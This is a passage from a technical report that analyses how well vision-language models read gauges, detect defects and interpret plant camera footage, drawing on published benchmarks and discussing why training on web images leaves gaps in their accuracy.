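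arctan(tan 45° × cos 40°) = 37.5°

from vertical. Someone who ignores the perspective and converts this angle directly to pressure gets 6.39 bar, an error of 0.28 bar.

Comparing the needle with the adjacent marks avoids nearly all of this error, because the perspective moves the marks too. The 6-bar mark appears at 21.3 degrees and the 7-bar mark at 46.5. Judging the needle's position between them gives 6.64 bar, and finer marks would make the estimate more accurate.

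This doesn't remove parallax, which arises because the needle sits slightly above the dial. If a needle 40 mm long is 2 mm above the dial, its tip appears 1.7 mm to the side of its true position on the scale. That changes the reading by about 0.06 bar, up or down depending on where the photographer stands. Correcting the error requires knowing the viewing angle and the needle's height above the dial.

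Models seem to be bad at judging viewing angle. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), they had to work out how a camera had moved between two pictures of the same scene, and they often did worse than guessing. Conventional software that matches points between the pictures scored 0.99 on one dataset and 0.92 on the other. People did better when the change in angle was large. The most capable models also showed some promise on large changes, with an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.66 on the harder dataset.

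*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a new picture with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the two came from different camera views, with the largest drops among small and medium-sized models. This result is relevant to any inspection that compares a part with a reference picture taken from another angle.

Saxena and colleagues rotated and flipped pictures rather than moving the camera. Turning a picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, more than almost any other distortion they tried, and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9. Rotating pictures by up to 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine models.

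However, the loss from flipping overstates how much an unfamiliar orientation affects the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept the questions and correct answers the same. If a question asks which object is on the left, a model that correctly describes the mirrored image is marked wrong.

### Position in the frame

Moving an object within the frame removes no information unless part of it is cut off or it ends up in a blurred corner. A model should therefore give the same answer wherever the object is, but older models did not.

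Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how well five open models could read three-digit numbers placed at different points on a plain white background, always at the same size and sharpness. Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on a large amount of text in images, was nearly perfect at most positions when it had to pick the right number from ten, but its scores at its best and worst positions differed by 58 points. Most of the models had difficulty reading numbers on the right side of the image.

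Small shifts in position also mattered. Most models read a number better when a vertical boundary between two patches ran through it than when it sat inside a single patch, perhaps because the number then contributed to more of the vectors that the language part receives. The difference was around 10 points for Qwen-VL-Chat. A model could therefore read the same gauge differently in two photographs taken a few millimeters apart.

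All five models used small input images, from 224 to 448 pixels across, and their successors have different encoders and far more training data. We therefore can't use these results to predict how large the effects would be in a model from 2026. The test is still useful because anyone can repeat it by shifting one photograph in small steps and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Scale

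Shrinking a picture destroys information. Consider a crack 40 pixels long in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. At an input width of 336 pixels, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, the crack is

40 × 336 / 4,000 = 3.4 pixels

long. At a width of 1,344 pixels it is 13.4 pixels long.

The width of the crack is the bigger problem. If the crack is 4 pixels wide in the original, it covers only a third of a pixel in the small version. Averaging it with the metal on either side reduces its contrast to about a third, so a faint crack disappears. In the larger version it is still 1.3 pixels wide. A model that accepts the photograph at full size keeps the whole crack but may still miss it.

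Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of missing detail and small size separately. To remove detail, they shrank an image of a number and enlarged it again, which made it blurrier but left it taking up the same space. Accuracy rose steeply as the original height of the digits went from 4 to 8 pixels, then stayed level. The threshold was the same for all five models and roughly where the researchers themselves could begin to read the digits. Below that height, the models failed because the image no longer contained the detail needed to read the number.

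Most of the models read digits of 8 pixels, which were just legible, better when they were enlarged up to 5.5 times, even though enlarging adds no information. Qwen-VL-Chat was the exception and did about as well at every size, so training can apparently fix this weakness. The crack example may involve both problems, although the 8-pixel threshold applies to digits, not cracks. At 3.4 pixels there is probably too little left to see, and even at 13.4 pixels a model might miss a crack that a person would find.

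The same study also grouped ordinary photographs by the relative size of the object or text the question was about. GPT-4V's accuracy varied by 7 points between the groups in one dataset and 9 in the other. But pictures with the smallest text also contained about twice as many other pieces of text as those with the largest, and Zhang and colleagues showed separately that such distractors reduce accuracy.

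For cameras that cover a wide area, pixels per meter is a more useful measure. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered a person outdoors at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 meters from a simulated 1080p surveillance camera. These distances give 187.5, 93.8 and 43.8 pixels per meter, so a person 1.7 meters tall is about 319, 159 or 74 pixels high. They also varied the time of day and the camera's direction and height.

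Yee and colleagues did not want to penalize models for missing a person whom humans could not see either, so they had people mark whether the person was discernible in 2,000 pictures. A classifier trained on those answers labeled the remaining night pictures. The researchers conclude that pixel density and imaging conditions strongly influence when models fail, and that model size alone does not explain the failures. Several small open models did better than the larger commercial one.

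In *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, Malikussaid and Gohar (2026) tested GPT-4V and a conventional defect detector on 70 drone images of wind turbine blades. The original photographs were 5,280 by 2,970 pixels, but the test used 640 by 640 versions. GPT-4V found 22% of the small defects, while the conventional detector found 85%.

Malikussaid and Gohar attribute the gap to the models shrinking the images further, to 336 pixels. This is plausible for LLaVA-1.5, which they also tested, but OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V's encoder. The detector had also trained on 325 pictures from the same collection, while GPT-4V had seen no examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from lost pixels.

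### Blur, resizing and the "visual quality paradox"

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's accuracy. The next table gives the average drop in MMBench score, in percentage points, for two of the model families that Saxena and colleagues tested.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
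| Heavy file compression (JPEG) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

Differences of less than about a point mean little with 869 questions. Compression made almost no difference, even at the strong setting, which leaves visible blocks in the picture. Mild glass blur, which looks like a view through slightly textured glass, did more damage than strong glass blur and more than distortions that look much worse.

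Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is the encoder, which has learned what typical patches look like. Glass blur scrambles the fine structure inside each patch, whereas dimming or compressing a picture leaves shapes in place. The team did not test this explanation directly.

Making a picture six times larger should keep all its detail, yet it lowered one model's score by up to 34 points. Shrinking pictures to 15% of their size does destroy detail, but it lowered the four model families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average. The researchers attribute the loss from enlargement to artifacts from interpolation, which fills in new pixels between the old ones, but that seems too small a cause for such a large loss. If the software cropped the enlarged pictures back to their old size, for example, most of each scene would be missing, and the test would mainly measure the effect of that.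 When photographs are resized before being sent to a model, it is worth checking what the model receives.

Damaging a picture can even seem to help a model. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) added noise, blur, snow or fog to the pictures in several tests. LLaVA-1.5's score on MathVista, a collection of math problems with figures, rose by an average of 1.1 points. They found that the model's attention became concentrated on fewer parts of the picture, and suggest that this helps it focus on what matters.

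A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 was hardly using the picture, since it solved only 23.3% of the problems to begin with. The more capable Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 61.6% and lost between 4 and 9 points from every change except fog, which made no difference.

Saxena and colleagues measured how much pictures matter by removing them. The models' scores fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. On MMMU-Pro, one of the smaller models did slightly better on average with damaged pictures than with clean ones. If a model can answer a question about as well without the picture, damaging the picture won't lower its score much.

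Inspection is the opposite case because the answer depends on small details in the image. Reading text in photographs is more like inspection, and Xing and colleagues found no paradox in that task. Out-of-focus blur reduced LLaVA-1.6's score from 63.8 to 51.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 77.9 to 54.2.

Asking a model whether a photograph is good enough to judge is not a reliable safeguard, because models often fail to identify distortions. *DistortBench* (Goyal et al.) tested 18 models on identifying distortions in four-choice questions. The best got 61.9% right, about the same as the average person (60.2%) and a little below a majority vote among people (65.7%).

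### The same questions before and after physical changes

In RoboStressBench, Wu and colleagues tried to imitate physical changes to the scene or the camera, whereas most of the distortions above are digital effects applied to a finished picture. The benchmark has 7,183 examples covering 16 types of difficulty, grouped under material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry.

The pictures come from three sources. Annotators picked 2,927 from existing datasets because each already showed one of the difficulties, and the researchers collected another 1,660 from the internet and with their own cameras. They made the other 2,596 by instructing an image generator to change one thing in an ordinary picture, such as adding glare, and leave the rest alone.

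The edited pictures allow a direct comparison because the models can answer the same questions before and after the change. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5, and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6, which started highest and dropped the most. These figures pool all the types of change, so they do not measure the effect of lighting or viewpoint separately.

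Two other model families started with such low scores that they had little room to fall. InternVL3.5 went from 10.0% to 9.9%, and Molmo2 from 12.2% to 11.5%. Their scores were probably low because of how the benchmark grades tasks in which the model has to draw a box around an object. The box counts as correct only if its overlap with the right box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. A box of exactly the right size fails if it is off by 3% of its width. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 almost never met this standard anywhere in the benchmark.

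The same rule may exaggerate the losses of the Qwen models. An image generator that adds clutter to a table can also move a cup by a few pixels. Annotators checked whether objects had moved and redrew the boxes if they had, but they could easily miss a shift of 3%, which is enough to make a correct box count as wrong.

It is also unclear how often the edits removed the evidence needed to answer the question. Annotators confirmed that the intended difficulty was visible, the question still made sense and the answer was correct. But they could have known the answer from the original picture, and Wu and colleagues report no human score on the edited ones. If a person can't find the object in the glare either, the lower score is due to the picture rather than the model. At least some of the evidence must have survived, because Qwen3-VL-4B gained almost 6 points on the full benchmark when another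 model corrected the pictures first.

The next table compares the two commercial models in the full results, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, with the open model that had the highest overall score. All figures are percentages, and some examples belong to more than one type.

| Type of difficulty | Examples | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting: too bright overall | 364 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
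| Lighting: too bright in places | 575 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 54.1 |
| Lighting: too dark overall | 521 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Lighting: too dark in places | 319 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
| Viewpoint: unusual angle | 212 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Viewpoint: object partly out of frame | 665 | 73.2 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Viewpoint: small object | 496 | 56.7 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Material: very dark surface | 711 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 48.8 |
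| Material: blends into background | 761 | 69.0 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Material: busy texture | 551 | 64.6 | 58.8 | 51.8 |
| Material: transparent | 575 | 60.7 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| Material: misleading reflections | 495 | 45.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Geometry: partly hidden | 1,205 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Geometry: bent or folded | 579 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Geometry: stacked | 865 | 27.1 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Geometry: cluttered | 1,658 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 31.1 |

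The table doesn't establish that stacking does more harm than bad lighting. It has no scores for the same scenes without the difficulty, and the types of difficulty may come with different tasks. GPT-5.5 answered 80.3% of the multiple-choice questions about spatial relations correctly but scored only 30.5% when it had to locate an object, so any type with many location tasks will look hard.

The table also ranks the models unfairly. All of them had to answer within 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the strict overlap requirement for boxes lowers GPT-5.5's score in particular. With a required overlap of 50%, GPT-5.5 got 80.3% of the boxes right, almost the same as the Qwen model's 82.0%. At 95%, it got 15.0% right and the Qwen model got 32.1%. A plant that only needs to know which valve is leaking could accept the 50% requirement.

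All three models scored lowest on pictures that were too dark overall among the lighting types, and on misleading reflections among the materials. Reflections may therefore also cause errors in inspections of bare metal, although the scenes come mainly from robotics research, with household objects and tabletops, rather than from inspections of welds or machined parts.

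## How well do models read instruments and scenes photographed in working plants?

In independent tests, models without special training misread most instruments and often fail to recognize what workers seen on plant cameras are doing. Google's robotics model had the best result, reading 93% of instruments correctly in the company's own test in April 2026. That test is hard to compare with the others, and several of the low scores come from models released in 2025.

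None of the tests reports separate scores for matching sets of web and plant pictures, so the low scores alone don't show how much the shift from web images hurts performance. For instruments, researchers have also tested models on clear photographs and computer-generated pictures. Models misread most of those too, so the poor quality of plant photographs can't fully explain the low scores.

### Instruments in clear photographs

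Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested models on MeasureBench, a benchmark with 1,272 real photographs of 26 types of instrument, including pressure gauges, ammeters, clocks, rulers and water meters. The photographs came from Google Image Search, team members and a commercial vendor. The researchers removed low-quality pictures, such as blurry or partly blocked ones, so the set is closer to web images than to plant photographs.

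An answer counts as correct if the unit is right and the number falls within an interval that annotators chose for that picture, such as 62 to 66 psi for one pressure gauge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 18 models, with 30.2% correct. GPT-5 scored 19.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 14.3%. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' performance.

The models nearly always identified what an instrument measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right value for only 30.7%. Many errors were small misjudgments of the needle's position, such as reading 4.4 amperes instead of 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80.2% right on digital displays, which have no needle or scale to interpret.

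*Tiny Scales, Great Challenges* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws 6,574 examples of scales from COCO, Open Images and Flickr, which are large collections of mostly everyday photographs. People read 97.4% of them correctly, and the best model read 42.6%. Models therefore do much worse than people at reading scales even in web images, not only in photographs from plants.

Lin and colleagues also generated 1,170 pictures by computer, 30 for each of 39 instrument designs. Some are flat drawings, and others are photorealistic scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The next table compares percentage scores on these pictures with those on the real photographs.

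| Type of display | Real pictures | Generated pictures | Gemini 2.5 Pro, real | Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated | GPT-5, real | GPT-5, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 711 | 750 | 31.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 9.7 |
| Linear scale | 361 | 300 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Digital | 96 | 60 | 80.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 48.3 |
| Several displays combined | 104 | 60 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| All | 1,272 | 1,170 | 30.2 | 26.3 | 19.8 | 16.9 |

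Overall, both models did slightly better on the real photographs than on the generated images. Part of that difference comes from the mix of instruments. If the generated set had the same proportions of the four instrument types as the real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 28.1% on it instead of 26.3%, and the difference between its two scores would shrink from 3.9 points to 2.1.

The totals obscure large differences between types of instrument. Both models did much better on real dials than on generated ones, but about half as well on real rulers and other linear scales as on generated ones. The two sets contain different instruments, so these results don't show that photographs make dials easier to read and rulers harder. But a model can fail to read a dial even without the problems of a real photograph, such as dirty glass.

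Guessing may explain part of the better result on real dials, because photographed instruments often show typical values, while the generated ones show random values. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock pictures. Watches in advertisements are usually set to that time, so a model that guesses it will often be right on advertising photos. Lin and colleagues also attribute some of GPT-5-Mini's correct answers to lucky guesses.

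A larger language component did not help much either. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, whose vision encoders are the same size, scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on the real photographs. Letting six models reason at length before answering made little difference. Detailed instructions for reading each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how well they perceive fine detail, since they seem to know how to read the instruments.

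Older software built specifically to read gauges did even worse. The researchers checked that two such systems worked on the systems' own test pictures, then tested them on MeasureBench's dials. One read 8.5% of the real ones correctly, and the other got 4.2% of the values right. Specialized systems can apparently lose more accuracy on unfamiliar pictures than general models do.

### Meters in difficult conditions

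Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DialBench*, assembled a larger set of 10,730 pictures of pointer meters, many of them tilted, blurred, badly lit or behind dirty or reflecting glass. They took frames from videos of people reading meters, added nearly 2,000 web images, and cropped every picture to the dial. They set aside 2,000 of the pictures for testing and the rest for training. Because the pictures are cropped, the model doesn't have to find a small gauge among pipes and cables, as it would in a plant photograph.

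Under the stricter measure, a reading is correct if its error is no more than 1% of the dial's range. On a dial from 0 to 10 with a mark every 0.2, that allows an error of 0.1, half the distance between two marks. GPT-5 met this standard on 7.8% of the test pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15.8%. When the allowed error was 5% of the true reading, they scored 15.7% and 23.4%. Both models did better on MeasureBench's real photographs, but the two tests use different instruments and scoring rules, so the difference doesn't show how much the difficult conditions lower accuracy.

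Many of the errors must have been large. GPT-5 was off by an average of 36% of the dial's range and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21%. If the true readings are evenly distributed over the scale, picking a random point on it gives an average error of 33%, and always picking the midpoint gives 25%. GPT-5 wasn't necessarily guessing, since a few wildly wrong answers, caused by a misplaced decimal point for example, can raise an average considerably. Still, readings with an average error this large are useless for monitoring pressure.

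Some much smaller models did better after training on the other pictures in the set. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, the weaker of the two models in the welding study, read 56.2% of the test pictures to within 1% of the range. The team's own model, which builds on an older open one, reached 62.4%. It did so with every picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so many of these photographs contain enough information for an accurate reading even at that size. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently weren't trained on the set, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking, but it does suggest that they missed information in the pictures.

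The trained models may have learned to read these particular dials better than dials in general. The dataset covers more than 300 types, but six account for over four fifths of the pictures. A model that has memorized a dial's scale only has to find the angle of the needle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does poorly on meters that were not in its training data.

They also report how their model did under eight difficult conditions. The figures below use the 1% rule.

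| Condition | Accuracy of the trained model (%) |
|---|---|
| Part of the dial's information missing | 78.3 |
| Tilted | 66.5 |
| Reflections on the glass | 64.1 |
| Blurred | 62.8 |
| Partly covered | 61.1 |
| Dark | 59.0 |
| Dirty glass | 58.6 |
| Overexposed | 58.0 |

The model did best on pictures with missing information, which should not make a dial easier to read. These pictures probably differ from the rest in some other way, such as the type of dial. In a related test of the model, accuracy on the six main types ranged from 47.4% to 77.9%, a much wider spread than among the other seven conditions in the table. Some groups may also be very small. The published percentages for partly covered dials are consistent with a group of 36 pictures, in which case one more correct reading would add almost 3 points.

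The table has no row for clean pictures, so it can't show how much any of these conditions lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues had both web images and video frames but don't report separate scores for them. Even with separate scores, a lower score on the web images could simply mean that the model hadn't learned the scales on their more varied dials.

### Moving needles in good light

Some models from 2026 also failed on gauges filmed under controlled conditions. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) made 54 videos of three instruments: a circular dial, a linear scale and a vernier scale, which uses a second sliding scale for finer readings. A testing machine moved the pointers at set speeds under steady lighting. The pointers either kept moving in one direction or reversed once, without the vibration common on real machinery.

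GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received five frames per second and had to follow the reading over time. Each video included a digital clock, which all four models read almost perfectly, so losing track of the time doesn't explain their failures.

To pass, a model had to keep its average error within 5% of the measurement range, and its readings had to have a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. Three of the models failed in every configuration. GPT-5.4 passed only in the opening and closing settings of a linear depth gauge. Gemini 3 Flash failed all ten runs on one configuration, with an average error of about 14% of the range.

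Models often repeated the same value for several frames while the pointer kept moving, then jumped to another. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models process a few snapshots instead of the whole video. Their circular-dial example fits that explanation, since all four models read the starting value correctly and three then failed to follow the needle. But in an example with a linear scale, the models misread the starting value.

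The test requires these models to both read a scale and follow movement, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would misread a still photograph. But it does show that they can fail without dust, poor lighting or a shaky camera. A plant would add those problems to the ones the models already had in the laboratory.

### Google's robotics models

Models look much better in Google DeepMind's own test. Graesser and Xu (2026) report results in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* for a model that interprets scenes and plans tasks for robots. Google developed the model's instrument reading with Boston Dynamics, whose robot Spot can walk around an industrial site and photograph thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses (small windows that show the level of a liquid).

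| Model, April 2026 | Instruments read correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with zooming and code | 93 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 without them | 86 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 23 |

In the first row, the model could enlarge part of the picture, mark points such as the tip of the needle, and run code to calculate proportions. These tools raised the score by 7 points. Even without them, version 1.6 scored 63 points higher than version 1.5, so most of the improvement came from the model itself.

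The 93% is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the number of pictures, the permitted error or a human score, or state whether Spot took the test pictures in working plants. A test that accepts any reading within 5% of the range is much easier than DialBench, which has a limit of 1%.

Gemini 3 Flash's results depended heavily on the test. It read two thirds of the instruments correctly in Google's test but failed every configuration of the moving-gauge test. The tasks are different enough that both results can be right. For the same reason, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.2% on MeasureBench and the 93% in Google's test does not measure progress.

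Google released a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on July 30, 2026. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026, model card). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says that Google tested it on ten types of instrument, including digital displays, rulers and liquid thermometers, and that it was the most accurate of the models compared. The wider range makes this a better test of general instrument reading, but it still comes from the developer and doesn't compare plant photographs with web images.

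Still, the progress from version 1.5 to 1.6 suggests that the 2025 benchmark scores are not a lasting limit. A plant considering a current model would learn more from testing it on a few hundred pictures of its own gauges than from any of these percentages. Even at 93% accuracy, a robot that reads 200 gauges on its rounds would misread about 14.

### Workers on steel plant cameras

Unlike reading a gauge, which requires precision about one object, interpreting surveillance footage requires a model to work out what several people are doing at once. Many existing tests don't cover this well. In its announcement of *VANTAGE-Bench*, Clemson University criticizes their reliance on broadcasts, web video and recordings from wearable cameras.

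*SteelBench* (Yarrabothula, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) uses footage from an operating plant. The researchers started with 149 hours of video and 10,024 candidate clips, removed near-duplicates, and selected 1,345. Annotators labeled each worker's activity, protective equipment and surroundings, along with any safety rules that applied.

Workers in the *SteelBench* footage are typically 7 to 10 meters from the camera and appear as figures of 80 to 200 pixels. If that is their height, a helmet on the smallest figures is about ten pixels tall. Dust, steam and the glare of molten metal also obscure some workers, and equipment or other workers often block the view.

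The best of nine models identified 42.6% of the activities correctly, compared with 84.6% for people. People may have got the other 15% or so wrong because the picture or the definition of an activity was unclear. The 42-point gap between people and the best model consists mostly of activities that people could recognize from the same footage, so it reflects the limits of the models more than those of the footage.

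The shift from web images may not have caused the 42-point gap. Dust and small figures may have confused the models, or the models may not have known what the activities in a steel plant look like. They might also have struggled with clear footage of several people doing different things. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test the models on similar activities in clean, close-up video.

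The 42.6% is also not an estimate of accuracy over a normal shift, because Yarrabothula and colleagues balanced the types of activity and chose clips from different levels of visibility. Rare activities therefore count for more than they would in continuous footage. A model that mostly recognizes common activities, such as walking, could be more accurate in daily use but would still miss the rare events that matter most for safety.

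Labels drafted by a model can inflate the measured accuracy of related models by up to 17 points unless people check them.

Recognizing the activity was often not enough. In 37% to 58% of the cases in which a model named the correct activity, its safety judgment was still wrong. Even if the model with the best activity score also had the lowest rate of safety errors, it would get both right in only 27% of cases:

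0.426 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.27

At the highest error rate, the figure would be 18%. If the safety question has only two answers, safe and unsafe, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so some models may have done no better than guessing.

Poor visibility alone is less likely to explain these safety errors, because the model had evidently seen enough to recognize the activity. But a safety rule can depend on a smaller detail, such as whether a worker who is clearly lifting a steel bar is wearing gloves. The gloves might be only a few pixels wide, and the model would need to see them and know that the rule requires them. The error rate combines failures to see such details with failures to apply the rule. No model passed more than two of the benchmark's five diagnostic checks.

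*iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) gives an example of a model's errors on an industrial video. The correct labels were someone operating a forklift incorrectly, the forklift carrying a heavy load unsafely, and a person escaping from danger. The model recognized the unsafe load but missed the other two. It also wrongly reported a person walking on a moving conveyor belt.

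## Why would training on web images leave these gaps?

People photograph some things far more often than others, and usually from a few angles. Training on those pictures gives a model few examples of unusual views and rare faults, and there is good evidence that models are less accurate on both. Two other proposed causes look less important. A model may have memorized some of the web images in a test, but when researchers removed close matches from the training data, accuracy fell only slightly. Vision encoders also pick up traces of the camera, but this probably matters mainly when the type of camera correlates with the right answer.

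Most of this evidence comes from CLIP and older image classifiers tested on everyday objects, so it can't show how much each cause contributes to errors on industrial photographs. Web training also made CLIP more robust than earlier models, and a model trained without web images would probably do even worse.

### Photographers choose the view

A seller who puts a drill online usually photographs it from the side, upright, on a plain table. Pictures from directly above are rarer, so a model sees fewer of them in training, and its vector for such a view may end up closer to a hair dryer's than to a drill's. Industrial plants offer less choice of angle, because a fixed camera has to go where there is room and a technician has to photograph a valve from wherever the walkway allows.

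In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) noted that large datasets consist of pictures people "want to share online". To test the effect of letting photographers choose how to take a picture, they paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home, following instructions on their phones. The instructions randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations of the object and one of three viewpoints (top, side or 45 degrees). The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object.

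They then tested six classifiers released between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs that was the standard training and test set for years. On the 113 kinds of object that the two sets share, the classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, people got about 95% right.

The rooms and the objects also differed, so viewpoint can't explain the whole drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that the classifiers were trained on pictures of single objects but tested on whole scenes. Part of the drop may therefore come from having to find the object in the scene.

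Barbu and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by comparing its best and worst settings, and found gaps of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object, so a room could rank best by chance. With only about 40 photographs per object and room, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst of four rooms, even for a classifier that ignored the background. These figures therefore overstate how much each factor matters.

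Later models did better. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists a small version of CLIP at 44% on ObjectNet and 63% on ImageNet. That 19-point gap is still large, though it isn't directly comparable with the older ones because the ImageNet score covers 1,000 kinds of object. A CLIP model trained on 413 million web images did no better on ObjectNet than one trained on the 200 million that remained after researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Apparently, adding more copies of common views doesn't help a model recognize objects in unusual ones.

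Viewpoint still affects accuracy when the test isolates it better. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) compares stable views, where turning the object slightly changes little, with two kinds of unstable view. Unstable views are either unusual or "accidental", such as a pipe seen exactly end-on, which looks like a ring. A simple classifier using CLIP's vectors got 89.6% right on stable views in one dataset, and 74.0% and 63.2% on the two unstable kinds. In the other dataset it got 98.8%, 95.2% and 77.5%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since people can't see the length of a pipe end-on either.

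Full multimodal models also seem to expect the usual orientation. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify how far a photograph had been rotated, given four options. Three models recognized 99% to 100% of the upright pictures, but their accuracy on the other orientations ranged from 5% to 93%. Answering "upright" whenever the orientation is unclear would produce much of this pattern. Training on web images would encourage that answer, because nearly all of them are upright.

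*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports a similar weakness with objects. Nine open models were right 84% of the time about whether an object had turned, but only 37% to 39% of the time about how far. On the second question, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people scored 89% to 93%. Both tests suggest that a model would struggle to report that a valve handle is a quarter turn from where it should be, though neither shows that a model fails to recognize a turned object.

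If models do worse because web photographers favor certain views, accuracy should depend on the angle of the photograph, not on where it was taken. A model should easily recognize a valve in a plant if it is photographed from the angle used in catalogs, but have trouble with the same valve in a showroom if it is photographed from below. Equal accuracy on usual and unusual views that show the same details would count against this explanation.

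### Rare things need far more pictures

A model can also do badly because its training data contained few pictures of the object, from any angle. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five large training sets and compared the counts with the results of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. They counted an image-text pair only if the caption named the concept and separate software detected it in the picture.

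For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ f

Here a sets the starting level, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in pictures. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million.

Undercut is a groove that the arc melts into the steel beside a weld and leaves unfilled. If a model recognizes 30% of undercuts after training on 1,000 pictures that show one and name it in the caption, and b is 10 points, it would need 100,000 such pictures to reach 50% and 10 million to reach 70%. We invented these numbers because we know of no published count for undercut, but they illustrate why collecting more of the web is a slow way to learn a rare fault.

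"Undercut" is a weld defect, but online the word also refers to a haircut and to charging less than a competitor. Counting captions that contain the word would therefore overestimate how many weld pictures a model has learned from, and the model may associate the word more strongly with haircuts than with welds.

Near-copies of the test pictures in the training data don't fully explain why models do better on common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell, but CLIP still did better on concepts that were more common in the training data. The same was true of models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures.

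The relationship compares different concepts, however, and rare ones may be harder to recognize for other reasons. A tropical kingbird, one of their examples of a rare concept, looks much like other kingbirds. Weld faults can also be hard to distinguish, since an undercut can look like a shadow along the edge of the bead. The slope b for a weld fault could therefore differ a lot from the average.

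More than two thirds of the concepts appeared a negligible number of times relative to the size of the training sets. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each set, so switching to another collection of web images wouldn't help much. On a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for more capable models, which suggests that larger models can partly make up for the missing images.

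In *AD-Copilot*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that multimodal models do poorly at finding defects partly because their training data contains few industrial images or precise defect labels. This explanation is plausible, though outsiders can't check it for commercial models. It also fits the Gemma model's failure to find overlap and excess reinforcement in weld photographs, although those faults may be hard to see in photographs, or the model may lack the knowledge to judge them.

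Researchers could test whether models miss weld faults because those faults are rare in the training data. They could count the pictures of a dozen kinds of weld fault in an open training set, then show clear close-ups of each kind to a model trained on that set. If accuracy didn't rise with the count, rarity would be a poor explanation for the missed faults.

### Knowing a picture and knowing its style

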